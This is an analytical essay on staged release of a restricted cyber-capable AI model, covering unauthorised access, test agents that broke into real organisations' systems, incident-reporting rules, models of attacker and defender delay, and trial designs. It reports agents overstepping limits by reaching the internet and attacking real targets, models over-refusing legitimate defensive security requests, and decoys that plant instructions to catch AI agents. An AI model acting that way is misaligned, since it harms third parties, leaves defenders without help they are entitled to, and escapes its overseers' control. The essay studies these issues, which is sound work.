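A restriction doesn't delay people who can get around it. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, and Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating.

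In August Anthropic confirmed unauthorised access. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that they could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Neither account says that these contractors were the forum group, but the two weeks match the time between Anthropic's announcement and Bloomberg's story, so it may well be the same incident.

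The delay was zero days for the forum group. Any estimate of attacker delay based on the official list of users is therefore too long for some people, and nobody knows how many. Anthropic learned of the contractors from an outside tip, which suggests its own monitoring might not have caught them.

No one has reported any harm from this access, but that reflects who got in more than it reflects the model. A few people apparently wanted to try a famous model, and their behavior is poor evidence of what an extortion gang would have done with the same key for two weeks. In the formula for averted harm, the probability of harm after a leak depends mostly on who finds it, and these cases provide only one or two samples from an unknown population of possible finders.

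### Accidents before release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, and no attacker was behind the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that was never intended for public release.

The break-in had precursors. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant the earlier events were, and testing resumed. A programme like the NRC's would have required someone to ask how likely each of these events was to lead to a break-in, not only whether it had.

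OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so attack records that depend on victims' reports would have missed both incidents.

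In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

A staged release can't prevent harm of this kind, because the harm happens before anyone decides on a release. The loss is the same under every release decision, so it cancels out when those decisions are compared. A developer can prevent it only by isolating its tests better or not building the model.

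The accidents are still relevant to restricted access. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three cases it disclosed in July. The organisations that get Mythos 5 use it without those safeguards, so such an accident is more likely to go unblocked among trusted users than among the public. Most of these organisations presumably give the model narrower tasks than those in a hacking test, which should reduce the risk.

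Investigators can rerun an accident caused by a model, unlike an attack by a person. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it was lucky that it stopped the first time. In Anthropic's simulation of another case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

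In late July, the UK's AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5, after deliberately giving them access to the real internet. According to ai.rud.is, the models acted against real targets in ten of those runs, or 8 per cent. These figures are the closest equivalents so far to the NRC's failure rates, but they apply only to particular tasks. Models that suspect they are in a simulation may also behave differently in a real environment of the same design.

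### Who has to report a near miss?

Almost everything known about these events comes from the companies responsible for them. Anthropic first described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values. Six weeks later it withdrew much of that explanation, writing that it should not have based such strong claims about what Claude believed on what Claude said. The correction counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also shows how much a company's account can change.

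Outsiders can't tell what a company has left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the August disclosures on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review part of the draft, and The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative.

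Disclosing near misses can also draw criticism. Less than two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the three cases, members of the US House of Representatives complained in a letter that it had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, they asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. These are reasonable questions, but a company that never searched its transcripts would not have received such a letter. Comparing companies by the number of near misses they report therefore penalises those that search most thoroughly. A fair comparison needs the number of runs searched and an estimate of how many cases the search would miss.

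Reactor operators don't have this choice because the law requires them to report. AI companies have much narrower duties. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four categories involve actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth can cover a near miss, because it applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

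Under that wording, Anthropic had no duty to report the contractors who used Mythos Preview, since they took no weights and nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because the duty would depend on whether the agents' unauthorised messages to one another count as deceiving OpenAI.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report serious incidents, which are mostly actual harms such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious cybersecurity breaches also count, so a break-in may be reportable even if nothing worse follows. The code calls for data on near misses only if they appear to be connected to a serious incident.

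Neither text would have required OpenAI to report the agents that reached the internet in May, unless the agents had deceived the company in the way SB 53 describes. In September OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, and that it was working on one (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Until such a standard exists, a rise in reported near misses could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have started looking for near misses.

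## Whom does a restriction delay, and what does it cost?

A restriction on an AI model can lead to some attacks while preventing others, because it delays some defenders as well as attackers. Suppose it stops 30 attacks, but 12 others succeed against organisations that could have found the flaw themselves with the restricted model. The restriction has then prevented a net 18 attacks. Counts of patched flaws and rejected applicants include only the gains, so they overstate the net benefit even if they are accurate.

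The size of the losses depends on who can get a substitute, and how quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminal groups, can steal a model, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign rival. Opportunists would attack if it were cheap and easy, but they don't go to such lengths. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer maintainers, who often lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives.

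### Who waits longest?

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). An immediate public release would give everyone the capability, so e^(−λ*t*) is also the amount it would add to a group's chance of having the capability by year *t*. The table is based on Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrative and not measured, and on the assumption that opportunists have almost no substitutes.

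| Group | Average wait under restriction | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by immediate release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists (λ ≈ 0) | Very long | About 0% | Nearly 100 points |

In this example, the restriction favours sophisticated attackers over defenders, because the attackers can expect to spend more of the restricted period with an equivalent model. Commey proves that this happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. If defenders are faster, the restriction favours them instead. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, a release would add 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders.

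Release is not necessarily the better policy just because attackers wait less than defenders. Opportunists gain the most from a release, as the table's last row shows. The capability may also be worth more to attackers than to defenders. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so a release still helps them more. Mythos Preview may also be more useful to attackers, since its clearest lead was in building exploits. Finally, a developer can end a mistaken restriction but cannot recall released weights, so a mistaken release does lasting damage.

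### The chance that a head start succeeds

Commey also calculates how likely a defender is to benefit from early access. Let *m* be the rate at which a defender with access gets protection installed, *s* the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and *t* the length in years of the window before public release. Early access succeeds if the defender gets protection installed before attackers obtain a substitute and before public release.

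The chance that the defender finishes in a very short interval d*u* around time *u* is *m*e^(−*mu*) d*u*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*su*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives:

P(success) = ∫₀ᵗ *m* e^(−*mu*) e^(−*su*) d*u* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the defender's chance of winning a race with no time limit. The second factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

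| Case | *m* | *s* | *t* | Chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| Similar speeds | 2.5 | 2.2 | 6 months | 0.48 |
| Similar speeds, window twice as long | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1 year | 0.53 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 2.2 | 6 months | 0.68 |

All the inputs are assumptions. The first case is Commey's example, in which defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. With those numbers, even an unlimited window would succeed only one time in nine. In the second case, *m* is Commey's illustrative baseline and implies an average of about five months from access to protection. The value of *s* assumes that attackers wait five and a half months on average, the midpoint of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In the last two rows, doubling the window helps much less than doubling the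 speed at which defenders install fixes.

Commey's formula assumes that attackers find a substitute at the same rate throughout the window. But when a company publishes a model's weights, every attacker can get them on the same day. In the second case, if the weights were published exactly five and a half months into the window and attackers had no other route, the chance of success would rise from 0.48 to 0.68 (1 − e^(−2.5 × 5.5/12)). The true figure could also be lower, because the formula leaves out leaks from the organisations with early access and patches that don't work.

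A success rate of 0.48 also applies only to defenders who have access. If they are responsible for half of the exposed systems and everyone else gets no protection during the window, about a quarter of exposed systems are protected in time.

### Four policies and no clear winner

Commey compares whole policies by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from attacks and the loss from being unable to recall published weights. Each of four policies was best in at least one of 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

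| Policy | Best in | Tends to win when |
|---|---:|---|
| Publish weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Misuse by opportunists is moderate |
| Selected defenders first, then publish weights with safeguards | 31.3% | Misuse is higher, but wide access helps defenders a lot |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% | Misuse is severe and attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Publish weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Misuse is very low |

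These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins 7.7 per cent of the time, and with wider ones it wins 32.3 per cent. Three of the four policies also end with published weights, which Anthropic has not offered for Mythos, so the results are little help in judging the company's own choices.

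Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to settle the comparison:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders need to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to get from access to working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
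- how much protection wider participation adds, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model's abilities into attacks or into defence
- how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender

AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag is only partial evidence of how long a restriction delays attackers. It compares the release dates of closed and open-weight models of similar ability, but an attacker may have had earlier access by another route, or may need months to get the open-weight model working.

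A developer also has little reason to measure what excluded defenders lose, since it doesn't bear their losses. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company can release too much if openness wins it customers while other people suffer the harm from misuse. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues include this conflict in a game between a laboratory, an attacker and a defender. The laboratory first commits to a release policy, which determines what the other two can do. The aim is to find a policy that balances public welfare against the laboratory's economic interests.

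### Attackers who hurry

In Commey's model, attackers find substitutes at a rate that doesn't depend on what defenders do. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models attackers who react to defenders. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before attacks begin, and liability for the harm from a breach gives it a reason to use that time.

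If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws soon, it hurries to find one first. This cancels part of the benefit of the bank's extra effort, and the bank can end up spending more on defence than it saves in expected harm. Making the bank liable for only part of the harm can therefore be better than making it liable for all of it. If the window is longer, liability should be at least as high, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets access.

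The same reaction would make the head-start formula overestimate the benefit of faster defenders. If doubling the defenders' speed in the table's last row also made attackers find substitutes 50 per cent faster (*s* = 3.3), the chance of success would be 0.59 instead of 0.68.

In Gans's model, the best choice is withholding, staged access or immediate release, depending largely on how valuable it is to make the AI model widely available. If that value is low compared with the harm expected even after preparation, withholding is best. If it is so high that each month of waiting loses more value than the bank's preparation saves, immediate release is best. Staging is best in between, when preparation prevents enough harm to justify a temporary delay. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staging becomes the best choice in more circumstances, although the best staging period isn't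 necessarily longer.

Gans's results are for a bank that starts with little exposure to attack. That may not describe the Glasswing partners' software, in which they quickly found thousands of serious flaws. But the incentive to hurry is plausible, because someone who held an unknown flaw in a Glasswing firm's product in April 2026 had a reason to use it before the firm found it. Zero-day attacks could therefore have risen at first even if the programme reduced them in the long run. Mosk's estimate for the first two months is too imprecise to rule this out.

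### When safeguards block defenders

The best-documented case of a restriction hindering a defender comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. They first tried leading hosted models, but the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials it contained, inside the company.

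Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". By Forlini's timeline, the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face does not say how much time its staff lost, and there is no sign that the refusals let the agents do more damage. Hugging Face also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Still, the attacking agents worked under no such limits, and a company without the hardware or skill to run GLM-5.2 would have found the work much harder.

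*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defensive security work. It used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, counting as refusals any answers too vague to be useful.

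| Request | Refused |
|---|---:|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Students who said they were authorised got refusals more often (21.8 per cent) than those who didn't (11.6 per cent). When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, so any difference in how sensitive the requests were doesn't fully explain the gap. The models may have refused more often because attackers also claim to be authorised. Students can reword a refused request, so the figures overstate how often defenders ended up without help. The models are old, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that the problem remained two years later.

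The remedy is for providers to verify users before an emergency begins. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, said after the break-in that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards. OpenAI was already vetting some security organisations by then, and Anthropic's Defense Access tier has covered incident response since October. A victim who applies only after a break-in may still have to wait.

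### Countries left out

European authorities complained early about being excluded. According to The Next Web, Germany's central bank called on the EU in late April to demand access to Mythos, arguing that European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had the model. Lawfare cites a report that the White House, by contrast, opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies.

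Anthropic agreed around the start of June to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June, the US issued an order that applied to foreign nationals, a term US export rules define broadly. The Harvard Law Review explains that it includes everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. Even Anthropic's staff abroad lost access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not begin testing until about three months after the agreement, and then without the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

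By the time the European Commission confirmed ENISA's access in September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers considered comparable to Mythos Preview. ENISA therefore waited at least as long for official access as attackers did for a substitute. But the US government caused part of ENISA's delay, and that part would not have occurred under Anthropic's staged release alone.

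Although ENISA got access late, European users of Windows or Chrome got the same patches as Americans. The delay mattered more for software that no Glasswing member was checking, such as programs a European bank had written for itself, and for mistakes in how organisations set up their networks. Nobody appears to have traced an attack to the delay, so the harm it caused, if any, is unknown.

### Small organisations and independent researchers

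*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) criticises the programme for starting with organisations that were already good at security, most of them large US firms. Hospitals, water and power utilities and port authorities hold sensitive data or run critical systems but have long underinvested in security. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains more broadly that "the little guy tends to lose" when companies or regulators decide who gets access.

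But access alone would not help many of these organisations much. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a hospital needs staff who can supervise the tool and fit it into systems that have to keep running. A hospital's *m* in the formula is so low that even a long window would probably end before it had installed anything. The US government's UPGRADE programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Such tools could help a hospital more than access to Mythos would. Small organisations can also benefit from the restriction without access, if the makers of their software use the extra time to fix it.

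Many volunteer maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, and an unrestricted release would probably have brought them more, from people less careful than Anthropic's reviewers. A maintainer might use the model to check reports and write patches, but somebody would still have to test and approve each change.

Independent researchers probably lost more, because they have the skills to use the model immediately. Until October they had no regular way to get a Mythos model with reduced safeguards. Many of those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code moved to other software, so their work was not wasted. They also had partial substitutes. Lawfare describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used software that coordinated older commercial and open-weight models to look for unknown flaws.

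### What wide access gives to opportunists

The strongest reply to all these complaints is that wide access also helps opportunists attack. A state that cannot get Mythos Preview can steal it or build something similar, but someone who would attack only if it took an afternoon will probably do neither. In Commey's comparison, the case for controlled access depends more on how much harm opportunists do than on how fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access is the best policy in 2.5 per cent of cases when harm from opportunists is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest. That share falls only from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent between the cases where attackers find substitutes most slowly and those where they find them fastest, again comparing quarters of the range.

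Opportunists are also most dangerous to the organisations that staged access leaves out. Ee and Kraprayoon think that many poorly defended hospitals and utilities have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks easy, obscurity will no longer protect them much. A public release in April would have let opportunists attack hundreds of such hospitals at once, using a tool that the hospitals themselves could hardly use.

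This argument depends on opportunists having no easy substitute, which became less true during 2026. They can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, and by AISI's estimates even a long attack costs little. Running a model themselves is not always practical, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, far more than most opportunists can afford.

Safeguards may still deter some opportunistic misuse. Commey assumes that default safeguards on open weights deter 62 per cent of it, while defenders lose 13 per cent of the benefit. Neither figure is measured, and the 62 per cent figure looks optimistic for GLM-5.3, because Anthropic's researchers usually got past its safeguards with simple techniques. But they were trying hard, and a casual user might give up after the first refusal.

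## How can a release be set up so that its effect can be measured?

Anthropic could have collected much of the missing evidence about Project Glasswing cheaply if it had planned to before launching the programme in April 2026. The designs below measure different things. For example, randomising the order of access measures the defender head start, and repeatedly testing public models shows when attackers could have caught up. No design measures the total harm prevented, but together they would replace several guesses in earlier estimates with data.

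### Drawing lots for the order of access

Mosk had to compare Microsoft and Google with Chinese router makers because Anthropic chose who got the model. If a developer instead draws lots to decide which eligible organisations get access first, the early and late groups differ only by chance. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial when every group eventually gets access.

A developer giving access to 150 organisations, about as many as Anthropic added in June, could divide them at random into three waves of 50 and admit a new wave every two months. For the first two months, investigators can compare the 50 organisations that have access with the 100 that don't. For the next two months, they can compare the 100 that have access with the 50 still waiting.

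Suppose, with invented numbers, that the organisations take 14 days on average to fix a serious flaw, and that their individual averages have a standard deviation of 7 days. The uncertainty in the first comparison is then:

standard error = 7 × √(1/50 + 1/100) ≈ 1.2 days

A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 3.4 days. That is precise enough to show whether access speeds up repairs by a quarter, or slows them by a quarter because staff are overwhelmed. Investigators should time only the repair of flaws that outsiders report. The first wave would also be fixing flaws that the restricted model found, and including those would mean comparing different kinds of flaws.

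Exploited flaws are much rarer. The Glasswing launch firms each publish about one exploited flaw every two months, but they include some of the world's largest software makers. If the 150 organisations each have a tenth as many, and access makes no difference, investigators would expect five in the first wave and ten in the other two combined over two months. If access halved the number in the first wave, the study would detect this only 8 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would require giving the first wave access about 16 months before everyone else, much longer than attackers waited for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview.

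It would help to measure an outcome between repairs and real attacks, such as whether professional testers using the best public model can break into each organisation. The developer could pay for these tests, which would need each organisation's consent.

| Outcome in the first two months | Level without access | Change the study has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to fix a reported flaw | 14 days | 3.4 days |
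| Organisations that testers can break into | 60% | 24 points |
| Exploited flaws per organisation per month | 0.05 | None (54% chance even if access stops all exploitation) |

The organisations still waiting should get the best public model and the same usage credits, so that the trial measures what the restricted model adds to a public one. Epoch AI found this comparison missing. A public model could also help them patch many vulnerabilities. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used its public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 within three weeks of the launch of a new scanning tool.

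The most critical defenders should get access first, if the developer can tell who they are. The developer could admit the 30 most critical organisations immediately and draw lots only among the other 120, comparing hospitals with hospitals and water companies with water companies. With three waves of 40, the smallest detectable change in repair time would rise only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.8 days, but the results would not apply to the first 30 organisations.

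How much the trial disadvantages the other organisations depends on why they are waiting. If the developer can set up only 50 organisations at a time, 100 must wait anyway, and the lottery only changes which ones. If the developer could admit all of them at once, it would be withholding protection for the sake of the study, which is much harder to justify when an open-weight equivalent may be months away.

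Patches that spread through shared code would make access look less useful than it is, as with synthetic controls. Putting organisations that depend on the same software in the same wave reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare. Like Mosk's comparison, the trial can't measure how long attackers are delayed.

### Sealing findings on the day they are made

A developer can measure how often others find the same flaws by using its own unpublished findings, if it can prove when it made them. A cryptographic commitment provides that proof without revealing the flaw:

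commitment = H(report + random number)

H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the report produces a completely different string, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the string or to find another report that fits it. The developer publishes the string immediately and keeps the report and the random number secret until the flaw is patched. If the hash did not include the random number, an attacker could hash thousands of guesses about where the flaw might be and see whether one matched. After the patch, the developer publishes both the report and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the report has not changed.

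Each sealed finding is open to rediscovery until somebody patches or discloses it. Suppose a developer seals 1,000 confirmed flaws that stay secret and unpatched for 90 days on average. That makes 90,000 flaw-days, or about 246 flaw-years. If outsiders independently report 40 of the flaws in that time, and attackers exploit two, the yearly rates are:

rediscovery = 40/246 = 0.16, or a 15 per cent chance within a year

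exploitation = 2/246 = 0.008, or a 0.8 per cent chance within a year

Allowing only for chance, the rediscovery rate could plausibly be between 11 and 20 per cent, and the exploitation rate between 0.1 and 2.9 per cent. The exploitation rate is useful despite its imprecision, because it directly estimates how often attackers find and use flaws that defenders have kept secret. It could replace two uncertain factors in the earlier conversion from fixes to averted exploitation: the share of flaws that others would have found and the share of known flaws that attackers exploit. It would still exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

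Sealed findings could also provide evidence about attacker delay. If outsiders rediscovered flaws much faster after GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, that would suggest that an unrestricted release in April would have had a similar effect. Investigators would have to compare flaws that had been sealed for equally long, because the flaws that are easiest to find tend to be rediscovered early.

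Anthropic's public ledger already uses commitments for confidential findings, but the dates are unreliable. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September, and that an entry's "public reveal date" was not the day it became public. A commitment proves only that a report existed when the commitment was published. Suppose Claude finds a flaw on 1 June, an outsider reports the same flaw on 1 July and Anthropic adds its commitment in September. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify that Claude found it first. The same problem affects the 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. With reliable dates, these could have started a rediscovery count.

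Only about a tenth of Anthropic's findings were in the ledger by September, and those were probably more serious than average. A useful count would require the developer to seal every finding automatically each day. This would take almost no computing, but people would have to compare new bug reports with the sealed findings. The developer would also have to open every commitment by a fixed deadline, because otherwise it could reveal only those that supported its case. It must not delay reports to maintainers to lengthen the observation period. Anthropic would not need to, since tens of thousands of candidates were still waiting for review in November.

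### Repeating the baseline tests every month

A restriction stops delaying attackers once they have an adequate substitute. For Mythos Preview, that date is disputed, partly because Anthropic's researchers and Barry judged GLM-5.3 by different tests. Running the same tests every month since April on the leading public and open-weight models would have reduced the disagreement.

The testers should decide in advance what counts as catching up. They could, for instance, choose the first month in which an open-weight model's success rate reaches 90 per cent of the restricted model's. Each capability needs its own date because, as Commey points out, a model can be an adequate substitute for finding vulnerabilities but not for breaking into systems autonomously or deploying patches. The head start for defenders who mainly need to find flaws may therefore end before attackers can build equally good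 exploits.

Anthropic supported the development of two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, partly so that researchers could track exploit-building over time. The monthly tests should also include private tasks that no model has trained on, with some harder ones held in reserve for when scores approach the maximum. Testers should rerun the restricted model as well, because better scaffolding can raise its score. If they compared a new open-weight model with the restricted model's score from April, the gap would then look smaller than it is.

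AISI's results on The Last Ones showed that ten attempts per model are too few. Fifty would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 30 per cent. AISI estimated that a long attack with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so fifty attempts on one simulated network would cost about $4,250 per model, and less for open-weight models. At that price, testing five models each month would cost at most about $21,000 plus the testers' salaries, which is little compared with the usage credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing.

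### Decoys that recognise AI agents

Monthly tests show when an equivalent model was available to attackers, but not when attackers used one. Decoys can help show this because they can test whether a visitor is an AI agent during an attack. For example, the text a decoy returns might include an instruction to run a harmless but unusual command. An ordinary attack program ignores the instruction, but an agent that reads the text with a language model may follow it. Response times can also help identify an agent, since it usually takes longer than a simple program to choose its next step but less time than a person takes to type one.

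No single clue is enough to identify AI agents when they are rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions come from agents, and a clue appears in 90 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the others. It would flag 90 agent sessions and about 1,000 others, so only 8 per cent of the flagged sessions would come from agents. Requiring a second, independent clue that is equally good would leave 81 agent sessions and about one false alarm.

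The most direct evidence so far is from autumn 2026, when Amazon's MadPot decoys captured the working memory of AI agents that attacked them. This proves that AI agents attack decoys, but it doesn't show whether such attacks became more common after an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview arrived. To find that out, Amazon or another operator would have to run the same decoys, with the same clues, from before a restriction begins until well after a substitute appears.

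Decoys could also measure what attackers can do. An operator could write a decoy program with a planted flaw that the restricted model can exploit but public models cannot in private tests. If attackers start exploiting the flaw soon after an open-weight model passes the same test, they have probably begun using the new capability. If they exploit it months earlier, either the private tests missed another tool that can do so, or human experts did it themselves.

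The operator has to isolate the decoys so that intruders cannot use them to attack anyone else, and replace the planted flaws once attackers publish them. Attackers can also tell their agents to ignore suspicious instructions. The operator can find out how many agents the decoys miss by attacking the decoys with its own agents. Even good decoys would miss most targeted attacks.

### Registering the analysis before access begins

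Mosk's estimates of how much disclosures rose range from 40 to 119 per cent, depending on the comparison group and the period. Each choice is defensible, but a company that could choose after seeing the results would be tempted to publicise the highest figure. Medical researchers deal with this temptation by registering their main outcome and method of analysis before a trial begins. For a staged release, the developer would also have to name beforehand the comparison group, the catalogue of attacks, the length of follow-up and the alternative decision it is comparing the release to.

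It should also commit to one or two main outcomes. If an analyst tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level and access affects none of them, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look statistically significant.

Without such a plan, a prediction can be too vague to test, as in Anthropic's May progress report. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, and the company expected "many more patches to land soon". Almost any later number would fit that prediction. Anthropic could instead have registered a prediction that maintainers would patch at least half of the 530 flaws by 20 August, 90 days later. If they didn't, Anthropic would have had to explain why, and perhaps spend more on helping maintainers and less on finding more flaws.

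Writing such a plan takes a few days and need not delay a release. If the list of participants would help attackers, the developer can publish a commitment to it and reveal the list later. The developer can also amend the plan after an unforeseeable event, such as the US government's order of 12 June. A dated amendment, written before anyone had looked at the data, could have explained how to treat the weeks without Mythos 5. Registering a bad comparison would not improve it, though. Chinese firms would have been a poor comparison for Microsoft even if Mosk had registered them in 2025.

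### Who can check the records?

A developer that runs its own trial and keeps the data secret asks the public to trust it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had in mind claims about models that covertly subvert their developers, but the same approach would suit a registered claim about a staged release. The assessors would need to see records of who had access and when, the original reports of the sealed findings, and the logs of refused requests and closed accounts.

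In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was getting "employee-like access". The journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

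These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that METR review, though it did not veto or redact any of it. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets.

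Redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

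Records of a staged release may be easier to publish. White's reason for the redactions was that the information could help rival AI developers, but average repair times or a count of rediscovered flaws would hardly help them. The names of organisations with unpatched flaws would have to stay secret, and Anthropic could presumably redact them as customer data. Assessors could still publish totals.

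OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

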